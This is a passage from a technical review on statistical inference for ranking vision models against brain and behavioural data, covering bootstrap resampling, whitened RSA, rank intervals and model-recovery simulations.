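The four people may also have seen the same images, and A might lose on others. Schütt and colleagues separate several claims that a significant lead could support. The narrowest is that the lead would recur if the same people saw the same images again, which researchers can test with repeated measurements. This narrow claim is enough if the experiment covered everything of interest, as in a study of how motor cortex represents the five fingers. Vision researchers usually want to make claims about images they didn't show, and often about people they didn't scan.

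To claim that one model's lead over another would hold for new images or new people, researchers have to measure how much the lead varies when the images or people change. They usually use the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. For images, they draw a new set of the same size from the images they used, with replacement, and recompute the lead. They repeat this a thousand times, and the standard deviation of the leads estimates the standard error. Resampling people instead gives the standard error for new people.

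Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when tests comparing two models account for variation between people but not between images. They created pairs of models that were equally good over 1,000 images, then ran simulated experiments that each used a random subset of those images. The tests should have found a false difference in 5% of experiments, but the rate rose with the number of people and reached 60% with 40 people.

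Testing more people makes the problem worse because they all see the same images, so a larger sample gives a more precise measurement of the lead those images happen to produce. Suppose that the choice of images shifts the lead by about 0.02 in a random direction, the same for everyone, and that leads also vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.05. A t-test across people will then find a difference between equal models about 20% of the time with 10 people and about 46% of the time with 40.

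Resampling neurons separately matters less when there are enough animals, because each animal has its own neurons. In a simulation based on recordings from mice, Schütt and colleagues varied the mice, images, runs and cells. Resampling only the mice and images still gave the right standard error when there were at least 40 images. Many monkey experiments have only two animals, though, so researchers resample recording sites instead. The conclusion then applies only to other sites in those two monkeys. With several hundred sites, one model's lead over another may look very certain, but data from a third monkey could still reverse it.

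*Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit and makes no claim about people in general. It analysed data from two people who had each seen 10,000 images, resampling the images separately for each person. The two had only 1,000 images in common, so their agreement is mostly evidence that the result holds for different images.

Researchers also have to decide what to treat as one observation. Brain-Score's 3,200 IT images show 64 objects, so a claim about new objects requires resampling objects rather than images. Neuhof and Benjamini show how much this choice can matter, using a general knowledge test for language models that covers 57 fields, with 100 questions in each and 100 ways of wording the instructions. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, 15 models had clearly distinct ranks. When they treated each field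 as one observation, the average scores stayed the same but the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

### Why 4,950 pairs are not 4,950 observations

In RSA, 100 images give an RDM with 4,950 pairs, but each image appears in 99 of them. If noise shifts the pattern for one image, all 99 of its distances change together.

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) calculated the strength of this dependence in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. When the noise is even and the true distances are zero, two squared distances that share an image correlate at 0.25. Noise in the response to the dog image makes up half the variance of the dog-cat difference and half the variance of the dog-car difference, so the two differences correlate at 0.5 and their squares at 0.5², or 0.25. Distances with no image in common are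 uncorrelated.

Each distance shares an image with 196 others, so even a small correlation of 0.25 makes the variance of the average distance 1 + 196 × 0.25 = 50 times what it would be if the distances were independent. The average of all 4,950 distances is only as precise as the average of 99 independent ones. A textbook test of the correlation between two RDMs assumes independent points and would use a standard error of about 0.014, which can be far too small.

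The dependence also affects the score itself, because ordinary correlations give every distance equal weight. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for it by whitening. Let d be the list of measured distances, m the list of the model's distances, and V the matrix of covariances between the errors in the measured distances. The whitened score is

$$\frac{d^{T}V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{\left(d^{T}V^{-1}d\right)\left(m^{T}V^{-1}m\right)}}$$

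which gives less weight to patterns of change that noise easily produces. In earlier simulations, ignoring the dependence had led to between 3% and 12% fewer correct choices between models than the best possible test. Whitening recovered most of this loss in simulations of three fMRI experiments, one of which compared eight network layers on 92 images. The benefit grew with the number of images. Whitened scores tend to be high, often close to 1, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest including a baseline model in which all images are equally far apart.

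Whitening makes the score more sensitive, but its standard error still has to come from resampling images.

### Resampling images and subjects together

A model's RSA score is an average over people, so a simple formula gives its standard error for new people. A single image has no RSA score, so estimating the standard error for new images requires the bootstrap. Schütt and colleagues draw the images with replacement and rebuild the RDMs of the brain and of every model from the same draw. When an image is drawn more than once, the distance between its copies is zero in every RDM. These zeros would raise all the scores, so the researchers leave them out.

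To generalise to new people and new images at once, it seems natural to resample both in every draw. This makes the standard error too large. The variance of a lead has one part due to the choice of people, another due to the choice of images, and a third due to measurement noise and to particular people responding differently to particular images. Resampling people alone picks up the noise along with the differences between people. Resampling images alone also picks it up, and resampling both counts it three times:

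$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{subjects}} + \sigma^2_{\text{images}} + 3\,\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

Schütt and colleagues run all three bootstraps and combine them so that the extra noise cancels:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{corrected}} = 2\left(\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{subjects}} + \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{images}}\right) - \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the true variance is 0.0012, of which 0.0004 comes from people, 0.0006 from images and 0.0002 from noise. The bootstrap over people gives 0.0006, the one over images gives 0.0008, and the double bootstrap, over both, gives 0.0016. The formula doubles the sum of the first two and subtracts the third, which gives 2 × 0.0014 − 0.0016 = 0.0012, the true value. Using this estimate instead of the double bootstrap lowers the standard error from 0.040 to 0.035, so a smaller lead can reach significance. With few people or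 images, the exact version adds small correction factors. The estimate is also kept between the larger of the two single bootstraps and the double one, so it cannot be negative.

The corrected variance then goes into a t-test. The test's degrees of freedom are one less than the number of people or the number of images, whichever is smaller. An experiment with 8 people and 1,000 images therefore has 7 degrees of freedom, and adding images won't change that.

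Many studies run two separate tests instead. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups, and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories. With as few as eight groups, the networks matched high-level visual cortex at least as well as the 1,000-category networks. Mehta and Bonner chose each network's layer using separate images, and used the same resampled images for both networks in a comparison. They also ran a paired t-test across the eight people, and the same networks came out better.

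Passing separate tests across people and across images is good evidence, but weaker than passing one test that covers both together. Suppose a lead of 0.025 has a standard error of 0.010 across eight people and also 0.010 across images, with little noise in either. The lead is significant in each test, but the combined standard error is 0.014, so the lead is only 1.8 standard errors and is not significant.

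### Models with fitted weights

Researchers fit the weights of some RSA models to the brain data, as Storrs and colleagues did, so they have to test those models on other people and images. Schütt and colleagues therefore run a complete cross-validation inside every bootstrap draw. They fit the weights to some people's responses to some of the images, and test them on other people's responses to other images.

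Each cross-validation splits the data at random, and the luck of the split adds variance that has nothing to do with the experiment. Averaging over n different splits reduces this extra part to 1/n of its size. With two splits per draw, the variance without it is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = 2\,\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{two splits}} - \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{one split}}$$

Schütt and colleagues found two splits sufficient. Extra computing time was better spent on more bootstrap draws.

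Resampling the training images thousands of times means refitting the encoding model each time, which is rarely practical when the model has thousands of features. Researchers usually fit it once and resample only the test images or the people, so the standard error doesn't show how the ranking would change with other training images. Refitting the encoding models on a few different subsets of the training images would show whether the same vision model still scores higher.

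### False alarms and statistical power

In the simulations with equally good models, the tests that resampled images found a false difference less than 1% of the time, although they allowed 5%. A reviewer of the paper asked whether such cautious tests would miss real differences. Schütt and colleagues replied that their method misses fewer than the older double bootstrap, and that the less cautious tests failed when the images varied. They accepted that another method might gain some power by letting the false-positive rate rise to 5%. Their defence of the method is convincing, but because the tests are so cautious, a non-significant result is poor evidence that two models are equal.

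The tests also need enough data to estimate the standard errors accurately. Schütt and colleagues checked this on fMRI responses simulated from the layers of AlexNet, with random images and voxel positions. The estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images. With fewer images, the standard errors were too large, which makes false positives less likely. With very few people, a bootstrap over people made them too small, and the false-positive rate of the simplest version reached 12%. The rate for an ordinary t-test across people stayed at about 5%, so the t-test is the better choice for small groups if the images are fixed.

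The same simulations show which extra data increase power, the chance of detecting a real difference. The measure used is the variance between the models' average scores, divided by the variance of a model's score across repeated experiments. This ratio grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to an exponent, which was 1.581 for repeats of each image, 0.935 for images and 0.690 for people. Each change in the table doubles the total scanning time.

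| Change to the experiment | Measure of power multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Twice as many repeats of each image | 3.0 |
| Twice as many images | 1.9 |
| Twice as many people | 1.6 |

Repeats helped so much partly because the researchers used cross-validated distances. With N runs, cross-validation multiplies the part of a distance's variance that comes from noise alone by N/(N − 1). This factor is 2 with two runs, 1.33 with four and 1.14 with eight, so the extra benefit of adding runs soon becomes small. Strong noise in the simulations also favored repeats. When the noise was weak, the choice of images caused most of the variation.

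The order in the table isn't a general rule. The simulated people differed only in where their voxels lay and how each voxel weighted the features. Real brains probably differ more, which would make adding people more valuable. The measure also includes variation that moves all the models' scores together, which a paired test would cancel. Schütt and colleagues generally advise adding data along whichever dimension currently causes most of the variation. A pilot experiment can show which one that is.

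### Dozens of models at once

Forty models make 780 pairs. If all forty were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 39 false differences on average. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. It sorts the p-values, requires the smallest to be below 0.05/780, the next below 0.05/779, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false differences among those reported. Mehta and Bonner did this, and reduced the number of tests by comparing each network only with the 1,000-category baseline.

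The results of the paired tests can then give each model a range of possible ranks. With rank 1 as the best of M models, the range runs from

$$1 + (\text{number of models significantly better}) \quad\text{to}\quad M - (\text{number of models significantly worse})$$

If 3 of 40 models are significantly better than a given model and 20 are significantly worse, its rank lies between 4 and 20. Listing it as seventh on a leaderboard would greatly overstate how precisely the data determine its rank.

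Ranking the models in every bootstrap draw and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks gives unreliable intervals when models tie. In simulations with ties, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that such intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, against 98% for intervals built from paired tests. This is probably because if one of two equal models happens to lead in the original data, it will also lead in most of the draws.

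Confidence intervals that are each correct 95% of the time on their own can still mislead, because readers look at the top of a ranking, where scores are more likely to be inflated by chance. A claim about the top model needs wider intervals that have a 95% probability of all being correct together. Some papers report groups of tied models instead of intervals. These groups usually overlap, because model A may tie with B and B with C while A is clearly better than C, so it is wrong to divide the list into separate tiers.

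A user of a platform with many benchmarks may care most about how a model would rank on the next dataset. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* estimates this by computing a rank interval on each dataset, then taking a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. The method assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one population, but benchmarks built on recordings from the same few monkeys are not independent.

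*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out that ordinary rank intervals are valid for only one look at the data, but people check leaderboards repeatedly as results come in. The same problem arises when a laboratory keeps adding images until its favourite model is significantly ahead. The paper constructs intervals that stay valid however often people look. A simpler safeguard is to fix the amount of data in advance.

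### What a published ranking should report

Before believing the order of the models in a ranking, a reader needs to know:

- whether the order should hold for new images, new people or animals, or only new recording sites, and which of these the researchers resampled;
- how many people, images, distinct objects, repeats and recorded units the scores come from;
- which data the researchers used to choose layers and penalties;
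- the lead of each model over its rivals, with an interval from a paired analysis, and preferably the scores for each person;
- how many comparisons the researchers made and how they corrected for them;
- the range of ranks that the data allow for each model;
- the smallest lead that would matter, fixed before the scoring.

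## Testing whether the procedure recovers a known model

Significance tests show whether model A would outscore model B again in a new experiment. But if the analysis favours A for a reason unrelated to the brain, A can lead by a wide margin every time and still be the wrong model. Researchers can't detect this bias from real recordings, because they don't know which model is right. Model recovery uses a network in place of the brain, so researchers know the right answer before they start.

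They pick one candidate as the generator and compute its responses to the images of the experiment. They turn these into simulated recordings by taking about as many units as a real experiment records and adding about as much noise. Then they run the usual analysis on the simulated recordings, score all the candidates, including the generator, and note which one comes first. They repeat this many times with fresh noise, and then with each of the other candidates as the generator. The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each generator and a column for each winner. This invented example has three candidates and 100 simulations per generator:

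| Generator | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 60 |

With $C_{ij}$ as the number of simulations in which model j won on data from model i, the recovery accuracy is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_{ii}}{\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}}$$

which is 210/300, or 70%, against 33% for guessing.

The columns matter more once there is a winner on real data. Model A won 135 simulations but had generated the data in only 90 of them, so a win for A is right 67% of the time. Model C won 67 and had generated the data in 60 of them, so a win for C is right 90% of the time. A win for C is therefore better evidence, even though the analysis recovers A most often. Both percentages assume that the three models were equally likely beforehand and that one of them is true.

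### Six networks and no noise

Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung ran this test under nearly ideal conditions in *System identification of neural systems*. To find out whether scores reveal a network's architecture, they chose six networks that compute in different ways. Three were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), CORnet-S was recurrent, ViT-B/32 was a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 combines information from different image patches through fully connected layers. Each network in turn stood in for the brain. The researchers showed it the 3,200 object pictures from Brain-Score's IT benchmark and recorded a sample of 3,000 units from each layer, with no added noise. The matching candidate had the same architecture but had started training from different random weights, except for MLP-Mixer, whose candidate and target had identical weights.

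Ridge regression gave the right architecture the highest median score for most target layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some ResNet18 layers, the highest scorer was CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got that result from a brain area would infer that the area has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it, but ResNet18 has none. For other layers, some wrong architectures did not score significantly lower than the right one, even with 3,000 noiseless units.

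CKA ranked the right network first for every target, but some wrong networks scored almost as high, even when the target was MLP-Mixer and the right candidate was the target network itself. The margin over the wrong networks grew when Han and colleagues used all the units in each target layer instead of 3,000.

Even 3,000 units is a lot for a real experiment. Han and colleagues assumed about 400 recording sites in total, and compared this with estimates of 35 million neurons in V1 and 1.6 million in MT, a smaller area that responds to motion. Sampling the same fraction of a network would leave between 1 and 200 units per layer.

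To compare the tests, they computed an identifiability index for each target:

$$\frac{\text{score of the right model} - \text{mean score of the wrong models}}{\text{score of the right model} + \text{mean score of the wrong models}}$$

A right model at 0.80 and wrong models averaging 0.60 give an index of 0.14, and equal scores give 0. Because the formula averages the wrong models' scores, it can hide a high score from one of them. If five wrong models score 0.82, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.48, their mean is still 0.60 and the index 0.14, although the first scores higher than the right model. The index can therefore supplement the confusion matrix but not replace it.

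The choice of images had a large effect on the index. Han and colleagues compared the object pictures with 3,000 ImageNet photographs, 3,000 pictures from the web, and the 135 texture and noise images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. The texture and noise images gave the lowest index for both measures and all the target networks, even for early layers, which they should suit best. The web pictures did as well as ImageNet or better, although the networks were trained on ImageNet, so the test images don't have to come from the training set.

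Han and colleagues attribute the difference to how natural the images are, but the texture set is also more than twenty times smaller. With few images, a regression can't estimate its weights well. Uncorrected CKA, which they used, also gives unrelated systems higher scores with fewer images. If two layers each have an effective dimensionality of 30, their chance score is 0.22 with 135 images and 0.01 with 3,200. Both effects would shrink the index whatever the pictures showed. Repeating the comparison with 135 natural photographs would separate the two explanations.

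Han and colleagues also scored 15 networks, from AlexNet to large vision transformers, against real recordings on Brain-Score. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. The spread was larger only in V1, where three networks with a first stage built to imitate V1 did clearly better than the rest. The similar scores may mean that these architectures are equally good models of the brain. But the recovery test makes it at least as plausible that the regression can't distinguish them, since it sometimes failed to tell architectures apart when one of them was the right answer.

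AlexNet also predicted the brain as well as it predicted a second copy of AlexNet, or slightly better. If the score measured how alike two systems are, the second copy should have scored higher. The likely reason it didn't is an effect of the activation function, described by Thobani and colleagues, that makes linear regression underestimate the match between two copies of a network. A score of 0.6 against the brain should therefore be compared not with 1 but with the score a true match would get under the same procedure, which a recovery test provides.

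### How noise makes the right model lose

With noisy recordings, a model can lose on its own data even though its features are exactly right, because the regression still has to estimate their weights. Take the toy models with 10 and 200 features again, and suppose that the neuron's response is a weighted sum of model B's 200 features, plus noise. Model A's 10 features still account for 60% of the variance in the signal, and both models use ordinary least squares. Without noise, B predicts the neuron perfectly from slightly more than 200 training images. The table gives the number of training images above which B has the lower expected error:

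| Noise variance relative to the signal | Images needed for the true model to win |
|---|---|
| None | about 200 |
| Equal | about 680 |
| Four times (s = 0.5) | about 2,100 |

With 1,000 images shown once each and voxels with s = 0.5, the procedure would score the wrong model higher on average. A well-chosen ridge penalty would lower these thresholds but not remove them. In a recovery test without noise, the procedure would have achieved a perfect score at 250 images.

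Recovery also gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. If the generator's true score is 0.02 higher than every rival's, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.014, the generator comes first 84% of the time against one rival, 59% against five and 36% against nineteen. A recovery rate therefore applies only to the set of models that produced it, and identifying the generator is much harder on a leaderboard with hundreds of similar entries than in a test with six networks.

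### Twenty networks as simulated participants

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise and used human judgments instead of brain recordings. The judgments came from an online experiment in which participants saw three photographs at a time, from a set of 1,854 photographs of objects, and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fit 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of the 4.7 million choices in the dataset.

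They took the last layer of each network that represents the image, before any output of category scores, and fitted a matrix W that mixes its features. The similarity $S_{ab}$ between two images is the inner product of their mixed features. If b and c are the most similar pair, a is the likely odd one out:

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how random the choices are. If the dog and the cat have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 with the car, the model picks the car 79% of the time when T = 1 and 58% of the time when T = 2.

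Avitan and Golan set each network's temperature, T, to match how much people disagree. In a separate part of the dataset, about 30 people had judged the same 1,000 sets of three, and one person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. The researchers adjusted T until each network's simulated choices were equally consistent, regardless of how well the network predicted people's choices.

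In each simulation, one fitted network generated choices for new sets of three photographs. Avitan and Golan then fitted a new W to these choices for each of the 20 networks, using its original features, and predicted choices about photographs left out of the fit. They ran 600 simulations, 30 for each generating network, at each of 18 amounts of data.

Guessing would find the generator 5% of the time. The analysis found it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training trials, and still less than 50% of the time with 100,000, which is more than most behavioural experiments collect. Recovery levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million trials. The test was generous in one respect, because the generator and the matching candidate had the same original features. Han and colleagues' candidates mostly had to match a copy with different random weights, and a brain is surely less like any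 candidate than that copy is.

The failures were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained to match pictures with captions, often scored highest on data that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. To check whether networks with more features, and so more weights in W, had an unfair advantage, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its first 500 principal components. This gave all the networks the same number of weights, but recovery did not improve.

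A regression on the results pointed to two other causes. The first is how much the fitting changes a network's geometry, meaning the table of distances between its responses to the images. Generators that had to change more to match people were harder to recover, and candidates that had to change more were worse at predicting other networks' data. The CLIP network changed least, which probably explains why it won so often. The second is the effective dimensionality of the fitted features. Generators with higher effective dimensionality lost more often, as the example with 10 and 200 features would suggest, because data that depend on many dimensions take more trials to learn.

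### Better prediction, worse identification

If W causes the problem, the obvious fix is to restrict it. Avitan and Golan tried this with both the real human judgments and the simulated ones. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the real judgments, where chance accuracy is 33%.

| What the fit may change | Mean accuracy of the 20 networks | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 37–54% |
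| The weight of each feature | 49% | 40–56% |
| Up to 30 mixtures of features | 56% | 51–59% |
| Everything (full W) | 55% | 51–60% |

Fitting raised the average by about twelve points and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst networks. Under the full W, no single network was significantly better than all the others. In the simulations, however, the model that generated the data scored highest less often as the fit gained more freedom. A researcher who chose the analysis by its accuracy would therefore pick one of the worst at identifying the true model.

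The reason is that fitting removed much of what distinguished the networks. Before fitting, their tables of distances between images mostly correlated with one another at 0.2 to 0.5. After fitting, the tables were much more alike, because every network had moved towards the same human judgments. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern among families of networks, which their measures separated less well as the mapping became more flexible.

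These results concern behaviour, and neural data differ. A trial in the odd-one-out task yields one choice among three, while a recording yields continuous responses from many units at once, with noise that the units share. Avitan and Golan say that the severity of the trade-off for neural data can't be inferred from their results. Measuring it would take simulations of each kind of recording, with noise calibrated to that recording, which they leave to future work. Storrs and colleagues found that the differences between nine networks' scores in IT disappeared after fitting. This makes a similar problem in neural data likely, but it doesn't show how often the wrong model would win.

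Thobani and colleagues argue that prediction and identification need not conflict. Their best mapping between copies of a network was also the best at telling the layers apart, because it was flexible enough to allow for differences between copies but strict enough not to match layers that don't correspond. Soft matching was too strict to allow for those differences, and a seven-layer network used as the mapping was so flexible that it matched layers that don't correspond. On human fMRI data, regressions that forced most weights to zero predicted worse and separated areas worse than ridge regression.

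Their comparison of four networks with recordings from mouse visual cortex also weakens the case for strict measures. Stricter mappings separated the networks more when predicting the brain from the networks, but more flexible mappings did so when predicting the networks from the brain. When the scores were averaged over both directions, all the methods separated the networks about equally well.

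Avitan and Golan tested one kind of flexibility, the linear mixing of features, and found that it made the correct model much harder to recover. Thobani and colleagues argue for setting the amount of flexibility according to the differences between individuals, which Avitan and Golan also list as a possible remedy. But a mapping that identifies the same area in two animals may still fail to pick the right network out of twenty, so that ability needs its own recovery test.

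Avitan and Golan matched the simulated data to each restricted fit, so when they tested the analysis without fitting, the data came from unmodified networks. Real brains may well weight a network's features differently. An analysis without fitting could then choose a network whose relative weights happen to be right over the one with the right features, and these simulations would not reveal the mistake.

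### Recovering brain areas with RSA

The best evidence that a procedure can recover the correct model from neural data comes from RSA without fitted weights. Schütt and colleagues used brain areas in place of networks. They computed an average RDM for each cortical area from the fMRI data of five people who had each seen 50 images 35 times, and used these RDMs as the candidate models. Then they built smaller experiments from the same data and tried to identify which area each one had come from.

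They estimated the noise from the recordings to keep it realistic. After fitting the responses to the images, they shuffled each voxel's residuals in a way that preserved correlations over time and across voxels, then added them back at 0.1, 1 or 10 times their original strength. With at least 30 images and 16 runs, the RDMs distinguished the areas.

This test was easier than comparing a network with a brain. The candidate RDMs came from the same people and partly the same runs as the simulated experiments, so the correct area's RDM shared some noise and all individual peculiarities with the data. Schütt and colleagues' second dataset avoids this overlap. It was recorded in mice with calcium imaging, which tracks the activity of individual cells through a fluorescent signal. They compared the RDM of each of six visual areas in one mouse with the average RDMs of the other mice. Corresponding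 areas matched most clearly, so RSA can be used to identify an area in an animal that contributed nothing to the model.

Even if RSA can distinguish V1 from a later area, it may not be able to distinguish two networks that both resemble the later area. Areas of visual cortex perform different stages of processing, while most candidate networks have learned the same task from similar pictures.

Schütt and colleagues ran a closer analogue by turning each layer of AlexNet into simulated fMRI data. Each voxel averaged the units around a random position in the image, with random weights on the different kinds of feature. They added the lag of the blood-oxygen signal and noise that was correlated over time and between neighbouring voxels, then estimated the responses as they would with real scans. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the layer that generated the data in only 1.5% of comparisons,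 without correction for multiple tests. The rate was 0.3% when the simulations varied both images and people and the tests allowed for both.

These figures aren't comparable with Avitan and Golan's 80%. Schütt and colleagues counted an error only when the wrong layer's lead was statistically significant, whereas Avitan and Golan counted every simulation in which a wrong network came first. A cautious test produces few significant errors even if the wrong model often leads slightly. The layers of one network also differ more systematically than the top models in a ranking usually do.

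In a further simulation, Schütt and colleagues supposed that the researcher doesn't know how much of the image each voxel averages over. They compared the data with RDMs computed in several ways, some of which ignored the averaging. When they used RSA without fitting, a layer that had not generated the data consistently got the highest average score. They recovered the right layer when they allowed a small amount of fitting, either by choosing among several sizes of averaging region or by weighting four RDMs that covered the extreme cases.

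Recovery can require a little flexibility, provided that it represents something the researcher doesn't know, such as how voxels pool neurons. Four non-negative weights can't turn one layer's geometry into another's, but the full matrix W of a network with 1,024 features has over a million entries and can come much closer.

### Running the check

The check has to copy the planned experiment as closely as possible, because recovery depends on the noise, the number of images and the set of candidates. For an fMRI study with an encoding model, it would go as follows:

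1. Fix the whole analysis: the candidates, the layers, any random projection, the list of penalties and the way of averaging over voxels.
2. Choose one candidate as the generator, fit it to the real recordings, and take its predictions for all the images as the noise-free responses.
3. Rescale each voxel's predictions so that their variance equals the signal variance estimated from repeated presentations.
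4. Add random noise with the covariance between voxels that the repeats show, divided by the number of presentations of each image.
5. Run the analysis from the beginning, including the choice of layers and penalties, and record the winner and its lead.
6. Repeat with new noise, then with every other candidate as the generator, and fill in the confusion matrix.

Step 3 is easy to forget. Regression predictions vary less than the signal because they capture only part of it. Suppose a voxel has s = 0.5 and three presentations per image, so the ceiling on explained variance is 43%. If the predictions have 30% of the signal's variance and the researchers don't rescale them, the ceiling in the simulated data is only 18%, and the check will underestimate how well the procedure works in the real experiment. Multiplying the predictions by 1.83, the square root of 1/0.3, corrects this.

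The simulated responses in step 2 are still simpler than real ones, since a single layer with a linear mapping produced them. A harder version of the check replaces the generator in the comparison with a copy trained from different random weights, as Han and colleagues did. Researchers who can't train copies might at least drop some of the generator's units before scoring it. If the study is meant to generalise to new images, each repetition should also use a fresh sample of images.

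Thirty simulations per generator give a rough estimate of the recovery rate. If a model's true rate is 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and 100 simulations reduce it to 4. The computing time depends on the fitting. Avitan and Golan's simulations took about nine and a half minutes each, so the 600 simulations at one amount of data would have taken about half a day on their eight graphics processors. RSA and CKA without fitted weights take much less computing time.

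If the confusion matrix shows that two candidates often win on each other's simulated data, a ranking should report them as tied, even when a paired test finds a significant lead. If one candidate wins on every candidate's data, as the CLIP network did, its first place on the real recordings is weak evidence that it is the closest to visual cortex. Before seeing any real scores, researchers can run the check under several measures and choose the one that best recovers these candidates at this noise level. Running it with more simulated images or repeats shows how large the experiment would need to be to tell the candidates apart.

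### When the true model isn't a candidate

A procedure that fails the check can't support a ranking, because it picks wrong models even when the right one is available. Passing is weaker evidence, because the simulations always include the right model among the candidates. A real experiment never does, since no candidate is the visual cortex. At best, a ranking can identify a candidate that shares some important property with the brain, such as recurrence or a particular training objective.

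Han and colleagues tested this by leaving the target's architecture out of the list. They used a convolutional VGG13, a convolutional ResNet34 and a transformer, ViT-L/16, as targets, with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates, and asked whether candidates of the target's type scored differently from the others. Scores within each type varied so much that the two types often overlapped. These are the numbers of target layers for which the difference between the types was not significant:

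| Target | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 | 1 |

CKA was more reliable than regression when the right network was on the list. Without that network, CKA failed to separate convolutional networks from transformers for 15 layers, and regression failed for 10. A measure that passes the ordinary check may therefore do worse when the right network is missing, which is the situation that matters. Scores varied so much within each type that a study comparing only one convolutional network with one transformer could reach either conclusion, depending on which two it included.

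Avitan and Golan also tested how often the winner shared the right network's training objective or architecture when the right network was still on the list. They added ten networks, for a total of thirty, which lowered recovery to about 70%. They then grouped the networks by whether they were trained with labels, without labels, or by matching images to text. At the largest amount of data, the winner had the same objective as the right network in only 73.7% of the simulations. Since the right network itself won about 70% of the time, nearly all the wrong winners had the wrong objective too. The same held for architecture, where the winner was of the right type in 70.3% of the simulations.

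A high score may not show that two systems do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies simple linear networks, in which the hidden layer can change while the network's overall function stays the same. Its simulations scored how well one network's hidden layer predicts another's. Pairs of networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. The score depended mainly on whether the hidden representations were specific to the task. Linear networks are much simpler than vision models, but their functions are known exactly, which makes the comparison clear.

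Researchers can also test whether the procedure works when the true model is not among the candidates. For each simulation, they remove the network that generated the data and its close relatives from the candidates, then count how often the winner shares the generating network's value on the property under study. If the claim is that IT is recurrent, for example, they should simulate data from both recurrent and non-recurrent networks. Recurrent candidates should win only when a recurrent network generated the data.

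## Separating models whose scores tie

If the best models still tie after a paired test, or often win on each other's simulated data, researchers can analyse existing recordings in a more specific way or record responses to images that bring out the differences between the models. Both need care, because any extra measurement will put tied models in some order, even if that order is only noise.

### Forty-seven models and ten people

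*Only Brains Align with Brains* describes a typical tie in detail. Ten people watched three-second video clips in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers scored 47 models on 19 visual regions. The regions included the early areas, the ventral stream and the dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the brain and deals mainly with motion and position. More than half of the models were ResNet-50s trained on the same collection of 4 million indoor scenes, but on different tasks, such as finding edges or estimating depth. The others were trained on more varied material. Some learned to classify ImageNet photographs, some to match 400 million pictures with captions (the CLIP models), some to name the actions in videos, and one, VGGT, to reconstruct scenes in 3D. The V-JEPA 2 models learned from unlabelled videos by predicting the features of hidden parts.

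The researchers counted a model as equivalent to the top one if its average fell within the top model's 95% interval, which they computed by resampling the ten people. The V-JEPA 2 family had the highest overall scores under both RSA and linear prediction, but in most regions several other models were equivalent to the best one. A paired test would probably separate a few of these tied models. The table gives the variance that linear prediction explained on new clips (R²) for five of the models.

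| Model | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| VGGT | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 trained to name objects in indoor scenes | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The scores separate the model trained on indoor scenes from the rest, which agrees with Conwell and colleagues' finding that training images matter most. The top three models in V4 differ in architecture, training data and objective, but the scores don't separate them.

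With linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded pairwise brain-to-brain consistency in almost every region. Even ConvNeXt-small, an ImageNet classifier that was not among the leaders, reached 1.01 times that level in the lateral region LO1. The researchers conclude that the benchmark is saturated for linear prediction, but this holds only when pairwise consistency is the reference. Predicting each person's responses from the average of the other nine people's gives a substantially higher reference.

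RSA showed no such saturation. In V1, the best V-JEPA 2 model reached 0.57 of the pairwise reference and a transformer trained to name actions reached 0.56, so models can tie even when they have plenty of room to improve. The researchers point out that there are many more ways to match the brain poorly than to match it well. Two models that each reach a little over half of the reference may differ from the brain in quite different ways.

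### The pattern of scores across regions

The researchers' own solution starts from the idea that a good model of V1 should not predict higher areas as well as it predicts V1, because features become more complex along the visual stream. They therefore look at how a model's scores vary across all 19 regions. For people, they take region r in one person and score how well it matches each region t in another person:

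$$\alpha_r = \left[s(r,1),\; s(r,2),\; \ldots,\; s(r,19)\right]$$

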